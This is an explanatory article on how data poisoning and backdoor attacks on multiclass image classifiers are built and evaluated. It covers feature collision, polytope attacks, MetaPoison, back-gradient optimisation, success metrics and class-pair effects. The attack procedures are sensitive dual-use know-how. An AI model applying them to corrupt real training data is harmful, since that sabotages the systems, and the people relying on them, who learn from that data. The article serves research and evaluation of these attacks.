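# How data poisoning attacks on multiclass image classifiers are tested

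## What is data poisoning, and what does one experiment consist of?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model makes errors that suit the attacker. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as *cat*, *ship* or *stop sign*. Poisoning is a practical concern because many large datasets consist of pictures that automated programs collect from the web, and nobody inspects them all. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Open Images, a collection of about 9 million images from sources that are often unknown. In an experiment, the researchers both make the poisoned examples and train the *victim*, the model that learns from the poisoned data.

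### How a classifier learns from its data

An image classifier today is usually a neural network, a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each image, the network computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2 for *cat*, 1 for *dog* and 0 for *frog* become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier predicts *cat*.

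Training adjusts the weights until the predictions agree with the labels in the dataset. A loss function measures the disagreement. For a single image, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the image's label. In the example, the loss is about 0.41 if the label is *cat* and 1.41 if it is *dog*. The gradient of the loss is a list of how fast the loss would change with each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, each step uses the gradient computed on a new random batch of images, often 128 of them. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training takes tens or hundreds of epochs.

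The training procedure doesn't check whether labels are correct or images have been tampered with, so the attacker's images contribute to the training steps like any others. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) begins with the simplest attack, in which the attacker adds the image they want the victim's model to misclassify to the training set, with the wrong label. Lowering the training loss then also raises the probability of the wrong class for that image. An attacker who cannot plant false labels can look for correctly labelled images whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled image's gradient, so that training on them also pushes the model towards the wrong class. Finding the best such images is hard because the attacker would have to trace the effect of each pixel through the victim's entire training run, so practical methods approximate this.

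### What the attacker wants

The attacker's narrowest goal is to change the prediction for one test image, the *attacked image*. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier for dogs and parrots that labels one particular dog a parrot and gets nearly everything else right. The dog's correct class is the *true class*, and the wrong class the attacker chose is the *adversarial label*. Such an attack barely changes the results of the usual quality checks. When Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier of dogs and fish in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, its accuracy on test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

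A *backdoor attack* is broader because the attacker wants the victim to misclassify any test image that carries a chosen pattern, the *trigger*. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg used marks about the size of a Post-it note on traffic signs. They pasted a mark onto training images of stop signs and changed the labels to *speed limit*, and the network learned to associate the mark with that label. Two numbers describe the outcome. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test images that the victim assigns to the adversarial label, and *clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. A backdoor that ruins clean accuracy is of little use, since the victim's owner would probably not deploy the model.

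Other attackers want to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. In Cinà and colleagues' example, an attacker swaps the labels of some dogs and parrots, which skews the boundary that the classifier draws between them. Such attacks disrupt the whole service, and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) classes them as violations of availability. The narrower attacks violate integrity, because the system still works normally for everyone else. A drop in overall accuracy is easy to measure, so the owner can detect it too.

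Data poisoning differs from the better-known *evasion attack*, in which the attacker waits until after training and alters an image that the model is about to classify. The altered image is often called an adversarial example. Evasion requires control over the image at test time, which an attacker may lack. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition camera at a staffed security desk. An attacker who poisons the training data to get one particular image misclassified never alters that image. A backdoor attack requires the attacker to tamper with the training data and later place the trigger in front of the camera.

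### What the attacker may change

The poisons in *BadNets* are mislabelled, so a person who looked through the dataset could spot them. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) calls such attacks "dirty-label". In a *clean-label attack*, a term from Shafahi and colleagues, the attacker slightly changes ordinary training images, called *base images*, and leaves their labels correct. The attacker doesn't need to control the labelling and may only need to post the images online and wait for someone to collect them.

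Convention determines how slight the changes must be. A colour image stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, and the *perturbation bound*, written ε, is the most by which any of these numbers may differ from its value in the base image. A bound of 8/255 lets each number rise or fall by up to 8. The bound is an imperfect substitute for a person's judgement of how slight the changes look. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that two published attacks, run with their original settings, visibly spoiled the images. One had no fixed bound and made a cat unrecognisable; the other had a bound of 25.5/255 and left heavy noise.

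The attacker is also limited in the number of poisons, and a single figure for this limit can mislead. The *poison count* is the number of training images that the attacker alters or adds. The *dataset share* is that count divided by the size of the whole training set, and the *class share* is the number of poisons in one class divided by the number of training images in that class. Truong and colleagues report both shares, under the names "effective-poisoning-rate" and "poison-rate". In their set of flower photographs, replacing 71 of 710 daisies is a class share of 10% and a dataset share of 1.8%. Both shares also depend on whether poisons replace existing images or are added to them. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) added 100 poisons to a class of 800 images and gave the share as 12.5%, but the poisons made up 11% of the resulting 900 images.

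The gap between the two shares grows with the number of classes, so the make-up of the common datasets matters. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* gives the figures for the collection of small photographs used in most of these experiments. UCF's *CIFAR-10 & CIFAR-100*, a university web page, covers CIFAR-100, the related dataset with 100 classes. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet* describes a reduced version of ImageNet, the large photograph collection. MNIST, the oldest of the five, consists of handwritten digits.

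| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Training images per class | Test images | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | about 6,000 | 10,000 | 28 × 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 32 × 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 32 × 32 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 64 × 64 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | over 1 million | over 1,000 on average | 50,000 (validation set) | varies; often cropped to 224 × 224 |

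If all the poisons are in one class and the classes are equal in size, the dataset share is the class share divided by the number of classes. An attacker who poisoned every image of one class would reach a dataset share of 10% on CIFAR-10, but only 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet. The benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which is commonly used to compare attacks, allows 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and 250 on TinyImageNet when the victim trains on the full dataset. The poisons all come from a single class, so the TinyImageNet allowance is five times larger by class share (50% against 10%), even though it is four times smaller by dataset share (0.25% against 1%).

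### What the attacker knows, and how the victim trains

Experiments also differ in how much the attacker knows about the victim's network. In a *white-box* test, the attacker knows its weights. In a *grey-box* test, the attacker knows only its architecture (the design of the network), and in a *black-box* test, the attacker knows neither. An attacker without the weights usually trains a substitute network, makes poisons that work against it and hopes they also work against the victim. Biggio and Roli's definitions also consider knowledge of the training data, which their white-box attacker has and their grey-box attacker lacks.

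The effect of these labels depends on how the victim trains. In *from-scratch training*, the weights start as random numbers and the network learns everything from the poisoned dataset. In *transfer learning*, the victim starts with a network already trained on other data, and trains either a new output layer or the whole network a little further. If only the output layer changes, the rest of the network represents each image exactly as it did when the attacker made the poisons, which is a great advantage to the attacker. Shafahi and colleagues needed just one poison per attacked image in this setting. When they let all the layers change, the early layers adjusted until the network again represented the poison similarly to other images of its own class, and the attack became much harder.

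A strictly white-box test is hardly possible when the victim trains from scratch, because the victim's final weights do not exist when the attacker makes the poisons. Papers use the term inconsistently. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, call their attacker white-box because it knows the clean data, the architecture and the training scheme, although their victims start from fresh random weights. Geiping and colleagues call a similar set-up grey-box, which is the better name for both.

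### The trouble with "target class"

The terms for classes are more confusing. Papers use "target" to mean either the image under attack or the label the attacker wants the classifier to give it.

| Work | Name for the true class | Name for the adversarial label |
|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | target class | base class |
| Saha and colleagues | source category | target category |
| Geiping and colleagues | target class | poison class |
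| Truong and colleagues | source-class | poison-class |

When Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the attack of Saha and colleagues, they reverse the meaning of "target class" and use it for the class that supplies the images carrying the trigger. In an appendix to the same paper, "target class" is the class whose training images the attacker poisons. Readers comparing results across papers therefore have to check which class is meant each time. The terms "true class" and "adversarial label" avoid this problem. The symbol ε also has two uses. One relates to pixel values, but Xu and colleagues use it for the dataset share, as in "ε = 1%".

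### One trial on CIFAR-10

A *trial* is one complete run, from choosing the attacker's goal to checking the model's prediction. Geiping and colleagues describe their trials in enough detail to follow one from start to finish.

A random draw sets the goal and picks the base images. In one of the researchers' ten cases, the attacked image is number 5036 in the test set, its true class is *airplane*, and the adversarial label is *dog*. With a dataset share of 1%, the draw picks 500 base images from the 5,000 dog images in the training set, so the class share is 10%. The researchers record the random seed so that other methods can be tested with the same attacked image and base images.

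Next, the attacker makes the poisons using a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, already trained on clean data. A program adds small random changes to the 500 dog images and adjusts those changes over 250 steps, keeping every pixel value within 16 of the original. It repeats this from eight random starts and keeps the best set. The images still look like dogs and keep the label *dog*. The training set never includes the airplane image.

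The victim then trains a new ResNet-18 from random weights on the 50,000 training images, with the 500 altered dog images replacing their originals. Training runs for 40 epochs in batches of 128. The training program shuffles the images into an order the attacker cannot predict, and randomly flips and crops them. This is ordinary good practice, and the poisons have to work despite it.

At the end, the researchers test the victim on image 5036, unaltered. They record a success only if *dog* gets the highest score. Any other answer is a failure, even a wrong one such as *bird*, because the attacker wanted *dog*. This rule is stricter than counting every misclassification as a success, and Geiping and colleagues note that the victim usually stops predicting the true class before it starts predicting the adversarial label.

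One success could be luck, because random weights and random batches make each victim slightly different, so Geiping and colleagues train eight victims on the same poisoned dataset. If six of the eight classified the airplane as a dog, this case would score 75%. The published success rate is the average over all ten cases. The 80 networks are not independent trials, because each group of eight shares an attacked image and a set of poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues run 100 trials on CIFAR-10, each with randomly chosen images, and train for 200 epochs with a tighter bound of 8/255. Two papers can thus both report "success on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisons" after running quite different tests.

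For the other two goals, only the last step changes much. Saha and colleagues pasted their trigger at ten random positions on each of 100 test images, so they had 1,000 predictions to count from a single victim. For an attack on overall accuracy, the experimenter runs the victim on the whole test set and compares its accuracy with that of a second network trained on clean data, to measure how much the poisons lowered it.

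## What changes when a classifier has more than two classes?

Researchers first tested poisoning on classifiers with two classes, which keep the mathematics manageable. If a dog-or-fish classifier gets a dog wrong, it can only call it a fish. With ten or a thousand classes, the classifier could mistake the dog for many other things, so the experimenter has to decide which mistakes count as a success for the attacker.

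### The two-class experiments

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked linear support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary and tries to leave a wide margin on both sides. They used three pairs of MNIST digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0), with 100 randomly drawn images for training and another 500 as a validation set on which the attacker measured the damage. The attacker copied an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and changed the pixels in small steps, each time in the direction that most increased the loss on the validation set. In the runs they illustrate, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The changes to the image were visible; the lower stroke of a 7, for instance, straightened until it resembled a 1.

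Each single-poison result was the best of five attempts from different starting points, according to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a later account of the same experiment. Without the restarts, the attacker had to control at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same error rate.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, tested poisoning on a neural network that classified photographs. They froze all but the last layer of Inception, a pretrained network, and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish with 900 images of each. The clean classifier got 591 of 600 test images right. For each of the 591, they looked for a small change to one training image that would flip the prediction. They searched using influence functions, which estimate how a change to one training image would alter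 the loss on one test image. They succeeded for 335 (57%). Changing two training images per attacked image raised the figure to 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one of the 591 predictions.

They chose dogs and fish because the two classes look very different. They expected the attack to get harder as the training set grew. Each change was small enough to disappear when pixel values are rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 255. This made the changes invisible, but saving a poisoned image as an ordinary image file would also erase them.

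Shafahi and colleagues repeated the test on the same network and classes with a different method, feature collision, which makes the network represent the poison image almost exactly as it represents the attacked image. They attacked 1,099 test images, using one poison image for each, and every attack succeeded. They warn that a perfect score is unusual and attribute it to the last layer having more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images to fit (1,801), which let it fit every image exactly, including the poison.

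Shafahi and colleagues then added 900 images of cats to make a three-class task. All 100 attacks succeeded, with a clean accuracy of 96.4%. They suggest that extra classes can even help the attacker, because each class adds weights to the last layer. That argument depends on the size of the classes, and the cat class added 2,048 weights but only 900 images. With 5,000 images per class, as in CIFAR-10, the images would outnumber the weights and the layer might not fit them all. The three-class task is also only a small step beyond the two-class one, because the three animals look nothing alike.

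### Generic and specific errors

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) extended the description of the attacker to any number of classes. Researchers already distinguished attackers who want particular images misclassified (*targeted* attacks) from those who will accept errors on any images (*indiscriminate* attacks). The paper added a separate property, error specificity, which is whether the attacker wants a particular wrong class, called the adversarial label (an *error-specific* attack), or will accept any wrong class (an *error-generic* attack).

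The two properties can combine in any way. Someone who wants a face-recognition system to mistake them for another person, no matter whom, is planning a targeted, error-generic attack. If they want it to mistake them for the company director, the attack is targeted and error-specific. An attacker who just wants the system to fail as often as possible is planning an indiscriminate, error-generic attack. Biggio and Roli warn that some papers use "targeted" to mean error-specific, so readers can't tell from the word alone which kind of attack a paper tested.

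*Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (March 2017) had already reported poisoning ten-class networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so Muñoz-González and colleagues' claim to be the first to consider poisoning with more than two classes is too strong. Their more lasting contribution is the distinction between generic and specific errors, which leads to two different mathematical goals.

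### The attacker's optimisation problem

Muñoz-González and colleagues write the attack as one optimisation problem inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

> Choose *P* from Φ to maximise A(*P*) = L(*V*, *ŵ*),
>
> where *ŵ* is the *w* that minimises J(*T* ∪ *P*, *w*).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *P* | the set of poisons |
| Φ | all the sets of poisons that the attacker's limits allow |
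| *T* | the clean training data; *T* ∪ *P* is the clean data and the poisons together |
| *w* | any possible setting of the classifier's weights |
| J | the quantity that training minimises: the loss, often with a penalty on large weights |
| *ŵ* | the weights that result from training on the poisoned data |
| *V* | a validation set of clean images, which the attacker keeps out of training |
| L | the loss on a set of images, given their labels and the weights |
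| A | the attacker's score |

The first line describes the attacker's search for the poisons that make the result of the victim's training as bad as possible, and the second describes that training. The poisons affect the validation loss only by changing *ŵ*, so the attacker must work out what the victim would learn from a set of poisons in order to judge it.

This is the error-generic version, since the loss on *V* rises whenever the true class loses probability, wherever that probability goes. For an error-specific attack, the second line stays the same and the score becomes

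> A(*P*) = −L(*V*′, *ŵ*).

*V*′ contains the same images as *V*, but with the labels that the attacker wants the victim to predict. Because of the minus sign, the attacker now minimizes the loss on *V*′. The attacker can leave some labels correct, which favors poisons that don't cause errors on those images.

With more than two classes, a poisoning attack can make the true label less likely without making the attacker's chosen label more likely. Suppose a clean classifier gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.70 for *cat*, 0.20 for *dog* and 0.10 for *frog*, and after poisoning the probabilities are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70. The loss for the true label rises from 0.36 to 1.61, which is what an error-generic attacker wants. But the loss for *dog* also rises, from 1.61 to 2.30, so an attacker who wanted the classifier to answer *dog* is further from that goal. This cannot happen with two classes,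 because their probabilities add up to 1 and lowering one raises the other.

To improve a poison, the attacker needs to know how changing a pixel would shift the trained weights. For simple classifiers, earlier researchers calculated this using the fact that training ends where the gradient of J is zero. After a small change to the poison, the weights must settle where the gradient is zero again, which gives a set of linear equations for the shift. These equations involve a second derivative of J for every pair of weights, and a network with 450,000 weights has about 200 billion pairs. Shortcuts avoid computing all these derivatives, but they still require training to end precisely where the gradient is zero, which seldom happens with neural networks.

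Back-gradient optimisation, which other researchers had developed for tuning learning algorithms, avoids this requirement. The attacker trains a model for a fixed number of gradient-descent steps, *n* (the paper's *T*). Each step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. The program then runs the steps in reverse, adding each multiple back to recover the earlier weights and accumulating the effect of the poison's pixels on the attacker's score. It doesn't need to store the whole training history, and its running time grows in proportion to *n*. The attacker moves the pixels in the direction that raises the score, trains again and repeats. Muñoz-González and colleagues optimise one poison at a time and fix its label at the start.

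### The digit-recognition experiment

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on all ten MNIST digits. The target model was a multiclass logistic regression, which computes each class's score directly from the pixels, with no hidden layers. They used 60 training steps for each back-gradient calculation and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

For the error-generic attack, each split had 1,000 training images, 1,000 validation images and 8,000 test images. The attacker copied random training images, gave them random labels, and optimised their pixels. Adding 60 of these poisoned images, just under 6% of the enlarged training set, almost doubled the error rate. Randomly mislabelled images did much less harm. The attack increased errors to a similar extent across all ten digits, although 5 was easier to attack than most.

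For the error-specific attack, the attacker wanted 8s classified as 3s and had no preference about the other digits. The validation set *V*′ therefore contained only 8s, each labeled 3. The poisons started as copies of 3s and 8s with the two labels swapped. Forty poisons, less than 4% of the training set, raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50%, and most of the additional errors were 8s classified as 3s. The error rate on 3s also rose slightly.

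The poisons' share of the whole dataset makes this attack look smaller than it was. A random draw of 1,000 MNIST images contains about 100 of each digit, so the 40 poisons were added to only about 200 genuine 3s and 8s and made up roughly a sixth of the images with those two labels. The rise in error from 20% to 50% counts every wrong label given to an 8, including 5 and 9, so it doesn't measure how often an 8 was labeled 3.

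The paper's evidence on deep networks is limited, despite its title. Muñoz-González and colleagues ran only one test on a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, and used only the digits 1, 5 and 6. They added 10 poisons to 1,000 training images and repeated the test on five splits. The network's error rate rose slightly, but not significantly. Under the same conditions, logistic regression's error rate rose from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% under random mislabelling. Poisons made against logistic regression had no effect on the network, and poisons made against the network did no more harm to logistic regression than random mislabelling. Muñoz-González and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that they did not test deep networks thoroughly.

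Later researchers ran a larger test. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), they applied the back-gradient attack to the full MNIST dataset with 3% poisons:

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Time to make the poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.53 | 27 hours |
| Three-layer neural network | 98.04% | 0.37 | 239 hours |
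| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.09 | 2,153 hours |

The last attack took nearly 90 days of computing and produced a change too small to matter. Even for logistic regression, the error rate rose by only about a third. The smaller share of poisons may account for some of the difference from the original result, but the attack also weakened as the training set grew in a test on two digits with the share of poisons fixed at 3%.

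In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a small neural network that sorted email into two classes, spam and legitimate, and had only 100 training examples. Its error rate rose to as much as 25% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) dismisses the 2017 attacks on neural networks as ineffective because accuracy fell by less than 1%. That is fair for the 2017 paper's digit network, but not for its spam network.

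### Two definitions of success

Success at each of the two goals is measured differently. The *misclassification rate* is the share of attacked images that the victim assigns to any class other than the true one. The *attack success rate* of an error-specific attack is the share that the victim assigns to the adversarial label. Both rates can be calculated from a confusion matrix, which tabulates true classes against predicted ones.

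In an invented test with 100 images each of cats, dogs and frogs, the attacker wants the victim model to classify cats as frogs. Each cell gives the number of images before poisoning, then the number after.

| True class | Predicted *cat* | Predicted *dog* | Predicted *frog* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90 → 60 | 8 → 25 | 2 → 15 |
| Dog | 9 → 10 | 89 → 87 | 2 → 3 |
| Frog | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 98 → 97 |

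After poisoning, the victim misclassifies 40 of the 100 cats, so the misclassification rate is 40%. It classifies 15 of the 100 as frogs, so the attack success rate is 15%. The clean classifier already misclassified 10 of these cats, 2 of them as frogs, so poisoning raised the two rates by 30 and 13 percentage points. If the attacker's target had been *dog*, the same victim would have had an attack success rate of 25%.

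The error rate over all 300 images rises from 7.7% to 18.7%, which understates the damage to cats and doesn't show which wrong classes the classifier chose. The matrix gives only totals, so it can't show whether the two cats that the clean classifier called frogs are among the 15. The experimenter has to compare the two classifiers' predictions for each image, or avoid the problem by attacking only images that the clean classifier gets right, as Koh and Liang did.

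The same arithmetic applies when each trial attacks a single image, except that each cell then contains a number of trials. Like Geiping and colleagues, Shafahi and colleagues count an attack in their CIFAR-10 experiments as successful only if the model gives the image the adversarial label. The dog-and-fish experiment has only two classes, so counting any misclassification as a success gives the same result.

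### Chance levels and class pairs

The gap between the definitions grows with the number of classes. Suppose that poisoning leaves the victim guessing at random among *K* equally likely classes. It then misclassifies an image with probability (*K* − 1)/*K*, but predicts the adversarial label with probability only 1/*K*. With ten classes, it would score 90% by the first measure and 10% by the second.

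The number of possible error-specific attacks also grows. With *K* classes, an attacker can choose any of *K* true classes and any of the *K* − 1 other classes as the adversarial label, which gives *K*(*K* − 1) ordered pairs. The order matters because making the classifier label 8s as 3s is a different attack from making it label 3s as 8s.

| Classes | Ordered pairs | Chance of any wrong class | Chance of the adversarial label |
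|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 90% | 10% |
| 200 | 39,800 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A working classifier's clean error rate is a more realistic baseline than random guessing. If a ten-class model is 95% accurate and spreads its errors evenly, it misclassifies 5% of images before any attack and gives about 0.6% of images a particular wrong label. Real errors are spread much less evenly. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reviewed the mistakes that accurate models still make on ImageNet and described one type as *fine-grained*, meaning that the model confuses two similar kinds of organism or object, such as a wall clock and a sundial.

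In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) measured how often models confuse similar classes. They sorted most of the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 161 groups, each made up of classes that an untrained person might confuse, and examined 962 models. After setting aside predictions that correctly named something else in the picture, they found that confusions within a group accounted for up to 88% of the remaining errors on organisms and up to 50% on man-made objects.

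Groups of organisms contain about ten classes on average. If a model at the 88% end divided its errors within such a group evenly among the nine similar classes, and its remaining errors evenly among the 990 other classes, each similar class would receive nearly 10% of all errors and each of the others about 0.012%. Each similar class would then be about 800 times more likely to be the wrong answer, even without an attack. An experimenter who reports a success rate for French horns classified as cornets, another brass instrument, therefore needs the clean rate for that same pair, not an average over all pairs.

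The number of classes also affects defenses. For every ordered pair of classes, the backdoor detector in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign most images of the first class to the second. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. This takes 90 searches on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 999,000 on a dataset with 1,000 classes. Having too few classes causes a different problem, because many detectors look for a class that stands out from the rest, and with two classes there is almost nothing to compare. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) therefore tests each class separately against a fixed threshold.

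Testing every pair is even less practical when each trial requires training a new network. A hundred trials could cover all 90 pairs on CIFAR-10, but at most 0.25% of the pairs on a 200-class dataset and 0.01% on a 1,000-class one. Experimenters therefore have to test a sample of pairs, and a sample with many pairs of similar classes can give a very different success rate from one with few.

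## How are attacks on a single test image built and tested?

The goal of getting one particular image misclassified can be written as the optimisation problem of Muñoz-González and colleagues, with a *V*′ that contains only that image, labelled with the adversarial label. Practical attacks on deep networks instead minimise objectives that take less computation. Feature collision and its two successors, convex polytope and bullseye polytope, exploit how a trained network represents images, while MetaPoison and gradient matching exploit the training steps. All five attacks date from 2018 to 2020.

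In the formulas below, *a* is the attacked image, *b* is a base image and *p* is the poison made from *b*. The features of an image *x*, written *f*(*x*), are the outputs of the network's next-to-last layer. For each class, the last layer computes a logit by taking a weighted sum of the features and adding a constant. Double bars denote the length of a vector, so ‖*f*(*p*) − *f*(*a*)‖ is the distance between the features of the poison and those of the attacked image.

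### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues make each poison by solving

> *p* = the image *x* that minimises ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*a*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖².

The first term is small when the poison has nearly the same features as the attacked image, and the second is small when the poison still looks like the base image. The number β sets the balance between them. The program starts from the base image and alternates between a gradient step that brings the poison's features closer to the attacked image's and a correction that pulls its pixels back towards the base image.

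Suppose the attacked image is a fish and the base image is a dog. People label the poison *dog* because it looks like one, but its features are those of the fish. To classify the poison correctly, the victim's last layer has to move the boundary between the classes, which puts the fish on the dog side too. In the dog-and-fish experiment, one poison rotated the boundary by an average of 23 degrees, and the victims' median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. The main experiment used only the β term to limit the perturbation, with no fixed bound, but the attack still succeeded every time with a bound of 2/255.

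One poison is not enough when the victim retrains every layer, because the features then change. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with a victim that started from weights already trained on that dataset. Their attack worked when they used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image, and blended a faint copy of the attacked image into every one. With the copy at 30% opacity, the victim classified the attacked bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. When the goal was to have airplanes classified as frogs, 50 poisons succeeded against 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the 50 airplanes that the clean network was least sure of. These poisons made up only 0.1% of the training set, but the blending alone can change a pixel value by as much as 76 out of 255. The victim was a weak classifier, with a clean accuracy of 74.5%, because the researchers kept it small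 so they could retrain it hundreds of times.

### Surrounding the attacked image

Feature collision requires each poison to match hundreds or thousands of the attacked image's features at once, so traces of that image often become visible in the poison. A match in the attacker's network may also disappear in the victim's, since two networks trained on the same images develop different features.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found that a looser condition is enough. If the attacked image's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, any last layer that gives all the poisons the adversarial label must give it to the attacked image too. For each rival class, the adversarial class's logit minus the rival's is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so if this difference is positive for every poison,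 it is positive for any weighted average of them. For example, with two features and poisons at (1, 3) and (3, 1), an attacked image at (2, 2) is some distance from both poisons but halfway between them, so it must get the adversarial label if they both do.

All the possible weighted averages of the poisons' features form a shape called a convex polytope, with poisons at its corners. The attacker tries to place the attacked image inside this shape in several substitute networks at once. Leaving out a constant factor, the quantity to minimise is

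> Σᵢ ‖*f*ᵢ(*a*) − Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ *f*ᵢ(*p*ⱼ)‖² / ‖*f*ᵢ(*a*)‖²,

where *i* runs over the substitute networks and *j* over the poisons. The coefficients *c*ᵢⱼ cannot be negative and must add up to 1 in each network, and each poison must stay within the perturbation bound. The program alternates between finding the best coefficients for the current poisons and taking a gradient step on the pixels. It also switches off random parts of the substitute networks at each step (a technique called dropout), which has a similar effect to using many more networks.

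Zhu and colleagues trained their networks on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and then retrained each victim network's last layer on 500 others, 50 from each class. Five of the 50 ship images were poisons, making up 1% of the retraining set and 10% of their class, and the perturbation bound was 25.5/255. They attacked 50 frog images, one at a time, on victims with eight different architectures. The attacker had substitute networks of the same architecture for six of these (the grey-box tests) but not for the other two (the black-box tests). The convex polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more on most architectures, while feature collision's success rate never exceeded 50%.

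The test favoured the attacker in some ways. Zhu and colleagues chose training settings that made the victim fit its 500 images very closely, and they tried only one pair of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues also object to the comparison with feature collision, because one attack set a fixed bound on changes while the other only penalised large ones.

The convex polytope attack almost never worked when all of the victim models' layers were retrained. Applying the same objective to the outputs of several layers, instead of only the next-to-last one, raised the success rate above 60% in every grey-box test. GoogLeNet, whose design differed most from the substitute models, remained hard to attack.

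An attacked image near the edge of the polytope can fall outside it if the victim's features differ slightly from the substitutes'. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, therefore aim for the centre. They fix every coefficient in the formula above at 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of poisons, so the program no longer has to search for the coefficients. They report that success against victims that retrain all their layers rose by 26.75% over the best earlier attack, and that making the poisons was 12 times faster. Aiming at several photographs of the same object, taken from different angles, improved success on new photographs of that object by more than 16% without extra poisons.

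### Why training from scratch defeats these attacks

Feature collision and the polytope attacks need a trained network's features to compare images. A victim that starts from random weights has to learn its features from a dataset that already contains the poisons. A poisoned dog image looks like a dog and is labeled *dog*, so training tends to group it with the other dogs. By the time the network has useful features, the poison may no longer be near the attacked image in feature space.

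In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) tried feature collision against victim models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, aiming to have bird images classified as *dog*. The attack never succeeded, however many poisons they used. They concluded that the attacker has to take the training process into account.

### MetaPoison

MetaPoison returns to the two-part optimisation problem but follows only two training steps at a time. As before, *T* is the clean training data, *P* is the set of poisons and J is the training loss. Starting from weights *w*₀, the program computes

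> *w*₁ = *w*₀ − α × (gradient of J(*T* ∪ *P*, *w*₀)),
>
> *w*₂ = *w*₁ − α × (gradient of J(*T* ∪ *P*, *w*₁)),

where α is the size of a training step. It then measures the loss on the attacked image, with the adversarial label, at *w*₂. By working backwards through the two steps, it finds how each pixel of the poisons affected that loss, and adjusts the pixels to lower it.

Huang and colleagues follow only two training steps, whereas Muñoz-González and colleagues followed at least 60. Huang and colleagues argue that the first few steps contain most of the useful information and that later ones add numerical error. Following many steps also fits the poisons to one training run, which the victim will not repeat. Poisons made with a single network failed on freshly initialised networks for the same reason.

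The program therefore uses 24 networks, each at a different stage of training, and averages the loss over all of them. After every adjustment to the poisons, each network trains for one more epoch on clean data. A network that reaches the last stage starts again with new random weights. Over 60 rounds, the program adjusts the poisons against networks at many points in many training runs.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, 1% of the dataset. They limited the perturbations to 8/255 but also allowed a small shift in colour that this bound doesn't count. They attacked ten images for each of two class pairs, birds to be labelled *dog* and airplanes to be labelled *frog*. They had checked all the class pairs separately and considered these two representative. They trained six victim models on each poisoned dataset, and success rates ranged from 40% to 90% across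 the pairs and architectures. The victims trained without random flips and crops, but adding them lowered success only moderately.

An attacker can use the same method for other goals by changing only the loss. One experiment tested an error-generic attack, which aims for any wrong answer, using poisons from the attacked image's true class. Such an attack might suit someone who submits altered photographs of themselves to avoid being recognised later. When poisons made up 10% of the dataset, the attack succeeded against 100% of victims for birds and 95% for airplanes.

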